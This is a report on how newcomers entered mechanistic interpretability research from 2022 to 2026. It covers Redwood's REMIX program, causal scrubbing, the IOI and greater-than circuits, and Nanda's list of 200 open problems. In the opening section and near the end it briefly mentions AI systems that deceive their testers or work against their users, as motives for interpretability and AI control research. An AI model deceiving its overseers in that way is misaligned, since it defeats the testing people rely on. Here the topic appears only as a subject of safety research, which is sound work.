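# Training programs and open-problem lists as routes into mechanistic interpretability, 2022 to 2026

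## What mechanistic interpretability is, and why newcomers could do it cheaply

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal computations that produce it. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training on a great deal of data then produces a very long list of numbers that performs a task by a method nobody specified. Anyone with the model can look at all the numbers, but Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nobody knows what they mean. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

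Much of this work has a safety motive. Nanda said on the podcast AXRP in February 2023 that a very capable system might behave well because its goals are good or because it has learned to deceive its testers, and that it could be hard to tell which. Looking inside the system might help distinguish the two. From late 2022, newcomers could enter the field through short research programs, a taught course and published lists of open problems.

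### The parts of a transformer

Most of the models studied are transformers, the architecture behind GPT-style language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The last step, the unembedding, converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities for the next token. To write a sentence, the software adds one predicted token to the text, then runs the whole model again to predict the next.

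Each layer adds its output to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream, and each layer takes the sum so far as its input. Every token position has its own stream. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that beginners still use, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer. So at any position, leaving aside some rescaling:

final state = initial embedding + outputs of 144 attention heads + outputs of 12 MLP layers

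Attention heads move information between positions. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, then a head's output at position i is

W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

Here A_ij is the weight that the head at position i puts on position j, which is either i itself or an earlier position. The weights for each i add up to one. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies from j and how it writes the copy into the stream at i. Between attention layers, multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately.

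Because the final state is a plain sum, a researcher can replace one term with another and see how the prediction changes.

### Circuits and patching

A circuit is a small set of a network's components that together carry out one task. The standard way to look for one is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains with two prompts and three runs. In the first run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its internal values, called activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the value saved from the first run. If the output changes to "Paris", the activation at that spot carried the information that separates the two prompts. If the output stays the same,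 the researcher tries the next spot.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used a refined form of this on GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32, and it generally does. Their score was the total probability on valid end years minus the total on invalid ones, and it averaged 81.7% over 10,000 such sentences. For the contrasting prompt, they changed the start year to 1701. A component that depends on the start year will then raise the probability of numbers like 15, which are wrong for the original sentence, and lower the score.

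They tested each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in turn, swapping only the component's direct contribution to the output and leaving its effect on later layers unchanged. Patching a single connection in this way is called path patching. Swapping the last four MLP layers and one attention head had the largest effects. An MLP layer cannot read earlier tokens, so something else had to bring the start year to the end of the sentence. In a second round of patching, one step further back, they found a handful of heads that attend to the start year and pass it on.

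Hanna and colleagues then tested the whole circuit. They fed the 1701 sentences to nearly all of the model and the true sentences only along the circuit's own connections. The score was 72.7%, about nine-tenths of the original. When they swapped the inputs, it fell to −36.6%. They also found that when GPT-2 small is told the year a war ended and asked when it started, it wrongly predicts a later year, using the same components.

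Interpreting such results takes more care than getting them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the swap determines what the experiment tests. Copying values from a normal run into a corrupted one (a run on the altered prompt) tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted values into a normal run tests whether the behaviour needs that component. If the behaviour needs both A and B, breaking either one ruins it, so the second method finds both, but the first misses them because restoring only one has no effect. If either A or B is enough on its own, the first method finds both and the second misses them.

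Real models contain cases of this last kind. Some have "backup heads", which take over when an experimenter disables the main head and so make it look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. A patching result also applies only to the prompts used to obtain it. If an experimenter swaps Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country, patching will find the parts of the model that distinguish the two leaders but miss the parts that determine that the answer is a country. Researchers are still working out the limits of patching. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses, for idealised cases, which interactions between components go undetected when an experimenter patches one place at a time.

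### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Heads and layers are large units, and researchers would like smaller ones. Single neurons are smaller, but they often respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has neurons. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap a little. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n.

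A toy model, a very small network trained on a simple task so that researchers can study it in full, illustrates the idea. The model compresses a list x of feature values, most of them zero at any moment, into a shorter list, h = Wx. It then reconstructs x as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the error Σ a_i(x_i − x′_i)² small, where a_i is the importance of feature i. If features are rare, two that overlap in h are seldom active together, and the ReLU removes much of the remaining interference. The error is then lower when the model packs in extra features than when it leaves them out.

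A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network meant to undo the packing. Researchers train it to rewrite each activation of the model under study as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary with many more entries than the model has neurons. They then check what text activates each entry. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the method worked on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. The first programs and problem lists came before this, so they were limited to heads, neurons and toy models.

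### Who did this before 2022

Whether mechanistic interpretability is a small field or a fairly large one depends on who counts as working in it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name to Chris Olah, who coined it for a series of posts on image models that OpenAI researchers published on the website Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. Several of the people involved moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models. Academics in natural language processing had been studying neurons, attention and internal representations in language models since about 2016, and some of them also used causal interventions. They had their own workshop from 2018 and a track at their main conference from 2020, but the Anthropic work developed without engaging with theirs. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the label now sometimes means a method, sometimes any study of a model's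 internals, and sometimes just membership of Olah's intellectual circle. These different uses make the field's growth harder to measure.

### What was cheap and what was missing

GPT-2 small is free to download, and a beginner can train a toy model at home. Simple experiments on either take minutes, because patching only requires running a trained model a few more times. The greater-than project was a full research paper, yet its main patching experiments took no more than an hour on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and all the final experiments fit into a day. Smaller projects need less hardware. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, Nanda told participants in a weekend hackathon to copy a demo into an online notebook with a free GPU and not to bother with any other setup.

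There was also reason to think that researchers could learn about large models by studying small ones. Elhage and colleagues had found "induction heads" in models with two attention layers. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, so after "A B … A" the model predicts B. Nanda reported on AXRP that the Anthropic group had since found them in every transformer it examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. This is encouraging, but induction heads are only one mechanism, and an unusually simple one.

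Newcomers also had little to read. At the turn of 2023 researchers had perhaps three well-understood circuits in real language models, so a newcomer could reach the edge of what was known very quickly. But there was more relevant work than the reading lists showed. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular guides for beginners started their language-model reading in 2021 or 2022 and skipped the academic work before that, and that the newer community often reinvented earlier methods and rediscovered earlier findings. A short reading list made it easy to start, but it left out old arguments about correlation and causation that people then had to have again.

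Experiments that cost little to run can still be hard to design. Before building their tool, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students worked through a notebook on the logit lens, which applies the unembedding early to see what a model would predict partway through its layers. Of the ten who finished, nine found hints of something interesting with their own prompts, but they struggled to turn these hints into general claims. One made so many variants of a prompt that there were too many graphs to look at. The group was small and used only one technique, but the results fit the expectation that a beginner can learn to operate the tools in an afternoon, while designing a conclusive experiment takes much longer.

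In early 2022 a beginner had almost nobody to learn mechanistic interpretability from. Elhage and colleagues knew of no comparable project on language models when they published in December 2021, so there was no course on how to do one. Labs had good software for looking inside models but rarely released it, and Nanda's free library TransformerLens came later. Most potential mentors worked at a few organisations and were busy with their own research. Researchers also had not agreed on what counted as an explanation. Each paper used its own tests, and Redwood Research's causal scrubbing, an attempt at a general one, appeared only at the end of 2022. Teaching improved fastest, and by April 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda could send beginners to a chapter of an online course. Standards of evidence have developed more slowly, and Barez and colleagues describe them as still evolving in late 2026.

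### Four routes and what a route can do

Four efforts aimed to fill these gaps. In the winter of 2022–23, the nonprofit Redwood Research ran REMIX, in which a group of newcomers investigated small language models. Hanna and Liu did the greater-than work there. MATS, a research program that places participants under experienced mentors, has had interpretability streams since 2022. ARENA, a taught course with coding exercises and interpretability at its core, began in 2023. Anyone could pick from Nanda's list of 200 open problems, which started to appear in December 2022, and other lists followed between 2024 and 2026.

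A route into the field can teach people skills they lacked. It can select applicants who are likely to do well, making them visible to mentors and employers. It can also direct people who could do research anyway towards particular problems.

Teaching, selecting and directing people look much alike from outside. Say a program admits twenty people and ten of them go on to publish in the field. If it taught them what they needed, it deserves a good deal of credit for the papers. If it was merely good at selecting people, most of the ten would probably have published without it, perhaps a little later. If it directed them, they would have published anyway but on other problems, so its value depends on whether its problems were better than the ones they would have found themselves. REMIX and MATS did some of all three, which makes their effects hard to separate. ARENA leans towards teaching.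 A public list cannot select anyone and, even if it includes tips, mainly directs readers to problems. It can direct thousands of readers at once with little effort, but it may direct them to the wrong problems.

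## REMIX, winter 2022-23: Redwood Research's attempt to run many small investigations at once

On 27 October 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, invited applications for a month-long program called REMIX, the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment. Redwood's research team had about 15 people at its largest. It planned to bring in another 30 to 50, most of them for December or January, and pay them to explain small behaviours of small language models. Applicants needed no background in interpretability.

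*Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022) explained why Redwood thought so many beginners could be useful at once. Until then, checking an explanation of a model's behaviour had required a judgment from someone who understood both the explanation and the behaviour in detail. A senior researcher can do that for a few projects but not for a few dozen. Redwood believed that its new method, causal scrubbing, removed much of this bottleneck. Given a precisely stated explanation, the method automatically generates many experiments and returns a single score, so a supervisor could quickly see which explanations had failed. Redwood also had several finished investigations for participants to imitate and an in-house software library that made complicated patching experiments quick to set up.

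Redwood also wanted to find possible hires among the participants and to practice running a large joint research project in case AI safety needed one later. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer and one of the call's writers, expected the research to be worth the money spent, but added that there were strong reasons to doubt this and that Redwood went ahead partly to train people and gain experience.

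### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Researchers usually tested an explanation by setting the output of part of the model to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measuring how much worse the model performed. *Causal Scrubbing*, a December 2022 series of posts by eight Redwood researchers, objected that this can push the model into states it never reaches in normal use, so it may break for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The researchers preferred to replace the part's output with the output it produces on some other input. The replacement is a value the model produces in normal use, but it is unrelated to the current input. If the model performs just as well after the swap, it did not need the information that part carried about the current input.

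To use the method, a researcher writes down a simple diagram of the steps the model supposedly takes, and says which part of the model carries out each step. Redwood's example is a toy network that takes three numbers and answers true or false. Parts A, B and C read the numbers, and part D combines their outputs. Suppose someone proposes that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second number is above 3, and D answers "true" if either check succeeds. On this account C does not matter, and neither does the third number. Causal scrubbing then works backwards from the output:

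1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), for which the correct answer is "true".
2. If the account is right, any other input on which at least one check succeeds should produce the same answer from D. Pick one at random, say (8, 0, 4).
3. For (8, 0, 4), A's check succeeds and B's fails. So take A's value from a random input whose first number is above 3, such as (9, 2, 1), and B's value from a random input whose second number is 3 or less, such as (1, 3, 8).
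4. A supposedly uses only the first number, so replace the other two numbers that reach A with numbers from a random input. Do the same for B, keeping only the second number.
5. C supposedly does nothing useful, so give it the value it has on a random input.
6. Run D on this mixture and compare its answer with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the account is right, D still receives one success and one failure, and still answers "true". If B also uses the third number, or if C does some of the work, the random values will cause mistakes. The researcher repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. The score is

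(loss with shuffled labels − loss of scrubbed model) / (loss with shuffled labels − loss of intact model)

A score of 100% means the swaps did not worsen the model's performance. A score of 0% means the scrubbed model does as badly as the intact model would if scored against shuffled answers.

Redwood tried this on two explanations, one of them for a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The explanation was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The explanation scored 88% when the researchers also spelled out how the first two heads did this, 84% when they instead spelled out the third head's method, and 72% when they spelled out everything. A single run of this last version could combine pieces from 51 different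 inputs.

The other explanation was the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. It scored only 35% in a model with two attention layers. The researchers then revised the account to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and receive information by several more routes, which raised the score to 86%.

### Why a high score does not confirm an explanation

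The test can reject an explanation only where the explanation treats something as irrelevant. The emptiest explanation, that every part of the model matters in some unspecified way, allows no swaps and so scores 100%. A high score therefore means little unless the reader knows how much the explanation ruled out. This is also why the parentheses scores fell as the explanation became more specific.

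A detailed explanation can also pass when it is wrong. If the first number in the toy example's data is above 3 exactly when it is even, every swap that preserves one property preserves the other, and the test cannot distinguish a size detector from an evenness detector. Real models also contain components that make the right answer less likely. If an explanation leaves these out, scrubbing disables them, and the remaining components look more effective than they are. This can hide that the explanation also missed something useful. Random swaps can also remove noise that was hurting the model, so that a worse explanation gets a better score. Some swaps are impossible because the dataset contains no second input with the required property.

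Redwood Research therefore treated a passing explanation as provisional, and proposed having an adversary try to lower its score by adding true details. Nadeau and colleagues also said in the call that the method could only reject explanations, but they still expected it to make reviewing much more efficient. That is plausible for bad explanations, since a low score is enough to send a project back. A high score saves less time, because someone still has to think about what the explanation left out, which takes the experienced judgment that Redwood was short of.

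### The indirect-object circuit

Participants modeled their projects mainly on Redwood's study of indirect object identification (IOI). Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy and colleagues wanted to know how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured the model's success by the logit (raw score) for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

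They found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others pass this on so that later heads pay less attention to "John", and the last group, the "name movers", copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit in effect picks the name that appears only once, which is a good shortcut for this kind of sentence but not a rule of English.

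This suggested a way to make the model choose the wrong name. In one test, David and Elizabeth are at a school, the next sentence mentions David again, and then Elizabeth gives a bone to somebody, so "David" is no longer the name that appears only once. With distractors like this, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. One of the researchers found these examples after thinking for about an hour. The group admitted that they could have found them by trial and error without the circuit, but the correct prediction did come from the explanation.

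The project was also a good warning to beginners about knockout experiments. In an early version, the researchers knocked out heads by replacing their outputs with an average over similar sentences. Knocking out the heads that detect repeated names seemed to do almost nothing, because every sentence in the average contained a repeated name. The average therefore still carried the information that some name was repeated, which the knockout was supposed to remove. When the group knocked out name movers correctly, backup heads made up for much of the loss. Nadeau and colleagues cited this compensation in the call as an example of how complicated even a simple behaviour could be.

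The researchers had picked IOI largely because it looked easy. The task has one clear answer, and a short program can generate thousands of sentences for it. It also seemed to require a few distinct steps, which are more likely than a vague statistical tendency to leave a recognisable structure in the model.

### Selection, the training week and the research

Applicants filled in a form, took online programming tests and had an interview. They needed basic Python, linear algebra and some experience with a numerical library. Anyone who did not know the transformer architecture first had to work through preparatory material and build a transformer. Nadeau and colleagues welcomed people who had done empirical work in any field, including economics and biology, because the job was mostly designing experiments and interpreting the results. They looked above all for people who would keep thinking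 of other ways a model might be doing a task and test them.

The program started with a week of training on Redwood's library and methods, in which participants followed a prepared curriculum and programmed in pairs. Redwood took the format from MLAB, its earlier machine-learning bootcamp. Participants in the second MLAB rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.2 out of 10 on average. REMIX participants would then investigate model behaviours, present their findings and criticise one another's. By default Redwood staff directed the research, and participants did not need to arrive with a plan.

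REMIX chose people for their programming skill and scientific temperament, taught them for a week, and then directed them to a particular kind of problem for the remaining three weeks or so of a month-long stay. Good results would be weak evidence for the value of the training week alone, because the selection of participants and the choice of problem could also have contributed.

### Streetlight interpretability

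Shlegeris explained in the call why the research might not be very useful. Redwood had chosen behaviours like IOI because it expected to be able to explain them. Shlegeris called this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The risk is that researchers explain many easy behaviours but learn little about how language models do most of what they do.

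Redwood already had some evidence for this. When its researchers first tried to find out how a model chooses between "is" and "was" as the next word, the choice seemed to depend on a huge number of small effects. Shlegeris guessed that this was more typical of language models than IOI was. If so, most behaviours would have no explanation in terms of a few human concepts.

Shlegeris still thought that streetlight interpretability "looks pretty good", because people could probably solve that part of the problem and each new example had taught Redwood something so far. But Shlegeris thought it plausible that returns would fall after about ten more projects. REMIX could reach that number in one winter, since even 30 people working in groups of three could do ten projects. The case for running the program once was therefore much stronger than for running it every year.

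### Redwood changes its mind

In November 2022, after the call but before most participants arrived, Redwood began getting causal scrubbing scores for explanations it had believed. In a comment under Redwood Research's posts a few months later, Shlegeris wrote that these experiments had convinced the group that all the explanations were substantially incomplete. The IOI circuit also did poorly when one of its discoverers tested it with two versions of causal scrubbing. The model kept about 50% of its original logit difference in the lenient version, which let information flow freely through all the MLP layers, and about 22% in the stricter one. Both figures varied enormously between input sentences.

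Interpreting the scores was harder. Shlegeris would have accepted 95% as a sign that an explanation was basically right, but did not know how to think about much lower scores. An explanation with such a score might be good enough for safety work and miss only minor factors, or it might be useless. He called it a "substantial mistake" to have thought he could interpret these numbers. This was a serious problem for the plan behind REMIX, which relied on the scores to make reviewing easier.

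Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt gave a fuller account in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* in January 2026. Greenblatt had led the work on "is" and "was", most of which Redwood never published. The work involved rewriting models of two to four layers as a sum of terms, starting with the effects of single words, then pairs, then triples. Greenblatt read a great deal of web text to see what each term responded to, and found the terms messy. They included a heuristic for capitalised words, a correction that subtracted from it, and further corrections to the corrections. He found no simple summary that reproduced the model's predictions.

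This result is informative because Greenblatt picked "is" versus "was" for its relatively large share of a language model's errors, without regard to whether it would be easy to explain. Any clue to the tense of a sentence bears on the choice between the two words, so one might have expected a messy result. Most of what a language model has to predict is like this, and few sentences are as tidy as the IOI ones. The models were tiny, though, and Greenblatt noted that the findings might not fully carry over to larger ones.

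Greenblatt drew a more general lesson about patching. If strengthening a mechanism strengthens a behaviour, the mechanism is part of how the model produces that behaviour, but people often go on to say that it is the whole explanation. Many smaller mechanisms may together matter more, and a researcher who does not measure how much of the behaviour the first mechanism explains will not notice them.

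REMIX had a week's holiday in the middle. Shlegeris remembered spending it walking around the classroom alone, increasingly doubtful that mechanistic interpretability made sense. Greenblatt recalled that both of them were already much more pessimistic before the program started. These memories are consistent if the November scores had shaken them and the holiday gave Shlegeris time to work out the consequences. The memories are three years old, but the call and the comment from early 2023 support the general direction. The comment was less certain than the podcast. By then Shlegeris had moved from thinking the explanations were seriously incomplete to being, in his words, "much more agnostic".

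Shlegeris and Greenblatt had another reason besides the low scores. They listed safety problems that might require looking inside a model, and for most of them they found an easier first approach that did not involve explaining the model in human terms. Redwood stopped this line of work within months and later turned to AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. On the podcast, both said Redwood should probably not have done interpretability at all.

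Others drew milder conclusions from causal scrubbing. When the posts came out, one commenter worried that the method set the bar too high for calling something a circuit. Another later pointed out that several explanations of toy models had passed the test, including one of how a small network does modular arithmetic. Those results are compatible with Redwood's view, which concerned models trained on ordinary text. Shlegeris thought one reason few people had taken up causal scrubbing was that it makes their explanations look bad.

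### The greater-than circuit

The main published result from REMIX is the study by Michael Hanna and colleagues of how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Hanna and Ollie Liu ran the first experiments together, and Hanna ran the final ones. Variengien, who had worked on the IOI circuit, supervised the project. They thank REMIX for many of the ideas, techniques and collaborations behind the paper, and Redwood for computing power and travel support after the program ended.

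Much of the skill was in setting up the task. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes some years as one token and others as two, such as "17" followed by "32". Because 1700 is a single token, "00" would be an odd continuation of "17" however well the model handled numbers. Hanna and colleagues removed all single-token years and combined the remaining years from 1100 to 1799 with 120 nouns for events with a duration, such as wars and pilgrimages. Besides their main score, they measured how sharply the model distinguishes the year just after the start from the year just before it. A model that always answered "99" would do well on the main score but fail this check.

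They had used patching to identify the last four MLP layers (8 to 11) and a few attention heads that bring the start year to the end of the sentence. To find out what each MLP layer did, they replaced its input with one from a sentence about the year 1701, testing its direct effect on the output separately from its effect through later MLP layers. They also applied the unembedding to each layer's output to see which years it favoured.

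| MLP layer | Loss of performance, direct effect patched | Loss of performance, effect through later MLPs patched | Pattern in its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% | Marks the start year, with no preference for later years |
| 9 | 28% | 32% | Favours years after the start year |
| 10 | 56% | 16% | Favours years after the start year |
| 11 | Not given separately | Not possible | Favours roughly the 50 years after the start year |

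The heads supply the start year, layer 8 mostly prepares information for the later layers, and layers 9 to 11 together do the comparison. Hanna and colleagues patched layer 10's 3,072 neurons one by one, and most made almost no difference. No single neuron can compute "greater than", because a neuron can only scale one fixed pattern of effects on the output, and the right pattern depends on the start year. But the combined effects of the ten most important neurons approximate the comparison.

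It is less clear how the neurons come to have the right strengths. When Hanna and colleagues plotted the model's internal representations of the start years, they lay in order along a curve, as if the model had a number line. To test whether this explained the ability, the researchers removed the plotted directions, and little changed. Erasing all the start-year information that a linear method can extract from the heads' outputs lowered the main score only from 81.7% to 64.7%. They concluded that the number line might not explain the ability.

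They also tried prompts that the circuit was not built from. For each one, they cut every connection outside the original circuit and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

- For "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", 98.8% survived.
- For the price of a luxury good that ranges "from $ 1732 to $ 17", it was 88.9%.
- For a rising list of years, such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17", it was 67.8%. Adding one more MLP layer and two heads brought this to 90.3%.

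In other cases the model uses the circuit when it should not. Given a war that lasted "from the year 732 BC to the year 7", it predicts a larger number, although years BC count down. On other prompts, the circuit would help but the model does not use it. After "1732 is smaller than 17", GPT-2 small repeats "32", using a different set of components. Hanna and colleagues placed the ability somewhere between memorising and understanding. The MLP layers might simply contain a table of which numbers follow which, and the model might use it whenever a sentence looks suitable.

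Redwood had promised in the REMIX call that causal scrubbing would be the common standard, but Hanna and colleagues neither used nor cited it. Their test is less strict because it scrambles everything outside the circuit while the parts inside always receive the true sentence. Causal scrubbing would also swap values inside the circuit, for example by giving an MLP layer a head's output from another sentence with the same start year, to check that the head passes on the year and nothing else that matters. So the 89.5% that the circuit recovered on the original task shows that they found most of the right components. It cannot be compared with the 72% for parentheses, which came from a test that also checked what the components do.

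The paper is nevertheless good evidence that the REMIX format could work. Two newcomers to Redwood's methods produced a careful, detailed account of a behaviour that nobody had explained, and they included the parts that did not fit. But neither was new to research. Both were at universities, and Hanna had another paper, on interpreting information extracted from language models, at a conference in May 2023. REMIX probably changed their choice of problem and methods, but it is much less likely to have turned them into researchers. The behaviour was also easy to study, because it had a clear right answer and a program could generate the sentences.

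### Automatic circuit discovery and other outputs

Another paper that REMIX supported is about automating much of the manual work of finding circuits. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) thank the program for support without which the work would not have been possible. They describe the method researchers had been using, in which a researcher chooses a behaviour with a set of prompts and a score, decides how finely to divide the model, and then patches one connection after another until only the important ones remain. Someone then still has to work out what the remaining parts do.

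Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching. It begins with the whole model as the circuit H and works back from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the value from a contrasting prompt and measures how far the circuit's predictions have moved from those of the intact model G. It drops the connection for good if

D(G‖H without the connection) − D(G‖H) < τ

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues had found all 68 by hand.

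Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC's results depended heavily on the choice of contrasting prompts and that the method failed in some settings. Still, within about four months of the program, software could often carry out the long series of patching experiments that made up a large part of the work Redwood had wanted to spread over dozens of beginners. People still had to choose a good behaviour, design the contrast and interpret the result, which are the parts beginners find hardest.

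In this case, REMIX mostly supported researchers who were already doing interpretability, so it is hard to credit the program with bringing them into the field. Conmy had already worked on the IOI circuit, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another of the five, had helped develop causal scrubbing.

Redwood also released its software library and the REMIX training material, but neither seems to have become a standard resource. One Redwood researcher told people who wanted to use causal scrubbing that writing it from scratch would probably be easier than using Redwood's code.

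Two papers are not many for a program that planned to take at least 30 people, although a month is short and most of the projects may never have aimed at publication. Redwood Research's page about REMIX describes its aims and lists no results. The unpublished projects may have taught their participants a lot, and some may have shown Redwood that a behaviour was too messy to explain, but those lessons were of little use to anyone outside the program. Shlegeris later regretted not working more like a biologist with the first microscope, looking at many things and plainly reporting what turned up, and 30 beginners could have done much of that work.

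### The anonymous critique and the replies

In March 2023 an anonymous group published a long critique of Redwood with a short passage on REMIX. They wrote that Redwood had brought in 30 to 50 junior people, and that many of the projects had too little research mentoring and failed in predictable and avoidable ways. They also wrote that Redwood did not intend to continue this research agenda for more than another six months, and asked whether the program had been justified even on optimistic assumptions.

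The claim about mentoring is hearsay. The critics said it came from conversations, but didn't name the people they had talked to or the projects that failed. Their figure of 30 to 50 participants is the range Redwood had announced in advance, so it may not be a count of who came. The claim is still believable, because a research team of 10 to 15 would have had to supervise two or three times its own number while doing its own work. The claim about the agenda is better supported, since Shlegeris and Greenblatt have confirmed that they were losing confidence in the agenda before and during the program.

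Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied that Redwood's most important error had been to grow too quickly. Its managers were inexperienced, and it had expanded before it knew clearly what kind of research it wanted to produce. Two people at Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, had warned about this several times. Thomas had worried that waiting for more clarity would slow learning and give fewer people a chance to contribute, but now thought this was wrong. Thomas expected a smaller staff to be better managed.

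This reply was about the whole organisation and did not mention REMIX, so it can't be read as admitting or denying that participants lacked mentoring. But the error Thomas described is the one the critics saw in REMIX. Thomas disagreed with them about the value of the research, and considered causal scrubbing Redwood's most significant output so far, ahead of the IOI circuit. Shlegeris also valued causal scrubbing, but because it had convinced Redwood to stop the research.

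Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported a benefit that the critics had not counted. Redwood's community had been ARC Evals' largest single source of hires, with three employees and two more people on trial. Barnes acknowledged being close friends with people at Redwood, but she was counting her own staff, which makes the figure fairly solid evidence. Her count includes people from MLAB and REMIX, people who had applied to Redwood and people who had worked there, so anywhere from none to all five could have come through REMIX. The hires suggest that Redwood was good at finding capable people for AI safety, but they did not add to the number of people working on mechanistic interpretability, because ARC Evals mostly studied what models can do, not how they work internally.

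## The list of 200 open problems, from December 2022

Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) is a series of eleven posts on the forum LessWrong: a getting-started guide, an introduction, and one post for each of nine research areas. Anyone could take a problem without applying, and nobody was responsible for checking the results. The series cost much less than Redwood Research's program that same winter, which paid newcomers to work on problems its staff had chosen.

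Nanda thought the field was full of easy discoveries and wanted to back this up with specifics. He wrote mainly for newcomers, so he picked problems they could soon make progress on, and warned that many important directions were too vague to include. Shlegeris's worry about streetlight interpretability therefore applies here too. This worry matters less if readers treat the problems as practice, but Nanda also hoped the series would give them a clear sense of what the field looks like, and a list of the easier problems can mislead them about that.

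Each area post explains why the area matters, gives research advice and background reading, and then lists the problems. Jay Bailey, a reader, soon copied the problems into the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, and another reader turned that into a sortable table on the website Coda, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The table has 339 numbered entries, not 200. Some are variants of one another, and a few just invite readers to find their own problem.

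| Area | Entries | Rated easiest (A) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 3 | How does one neuron in a one-layer model work, down to its weights? |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 5 | How does a model turn a person's name into a matching email address? |
| Algorithmic tasks | 33 | 9 | How does a small transformer sort a list? |
| Superposition | 45 | 6 | Does information about a token's position get dimensions of its own? |
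| Training dynamics | 38 | 6 | Why does a model learn five-digit addition in a separate jump for each digit? |
| Techniques and tools | 59 | 10 | Do induction heads have backups, as name movers do? |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | Do later layers contain families of similar neurons, as early layers do? |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 | Why does a tiny agent cut down trees faster than they grow back? |
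| Neurons and their features | 63 | 25 | Which neurons in larger models respond to complex concepts? |

Nanda graded the problems from A to D by difficulty and gave time estimates that he called very rough guesses. A beginner with some preparation might finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks. A B problem would take at least several weeks, though partial progress should come sooner. C problems are harder or vaguer, and could fill an internship of two or three months. D problems are ambitious ideas that someone would first have to turn into a project. The Coda table has 64 As, 169 Bs, 91 Cs and 15 Ds, so about two-thirds of the list consists of A and B problems, which Nanda considered approachable for beginners.

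The problems are often worded very briefly. One C problem is "Find edge cases where causal scrubbing breaks." Another problem, which Nanda graded between C and D, is "What's up with few-shot learning? How does it work?" A research group could spend years studying few-shot learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

Nanda also knew some areas much better than others. *200 COP in MI: Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* begins with a disclaimer that Nanda's expertise was in language models and that the post's views were "fairly uninformed takes". The list has many entries on techniques because, as Nanda wrote in *200 COP in MI: Techniques, Tooling, and Automation*, the field was young and had no established toolkit.

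### The getting-started guide and TransformerLens

Nanda's *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) mainly saved beginners from having to decide what to learn and when to stop. Most stages come with a test. For general machine learning, the test is training a small network to recognise handwritten digits. Nanda set this requirement low on purpose because people easily overestimate how much background they need. To learn the tools, readers work through exercises by Callum McDougall and should understand about 80% of the solutions. Nanda also wanted beginners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and trying things out on models.

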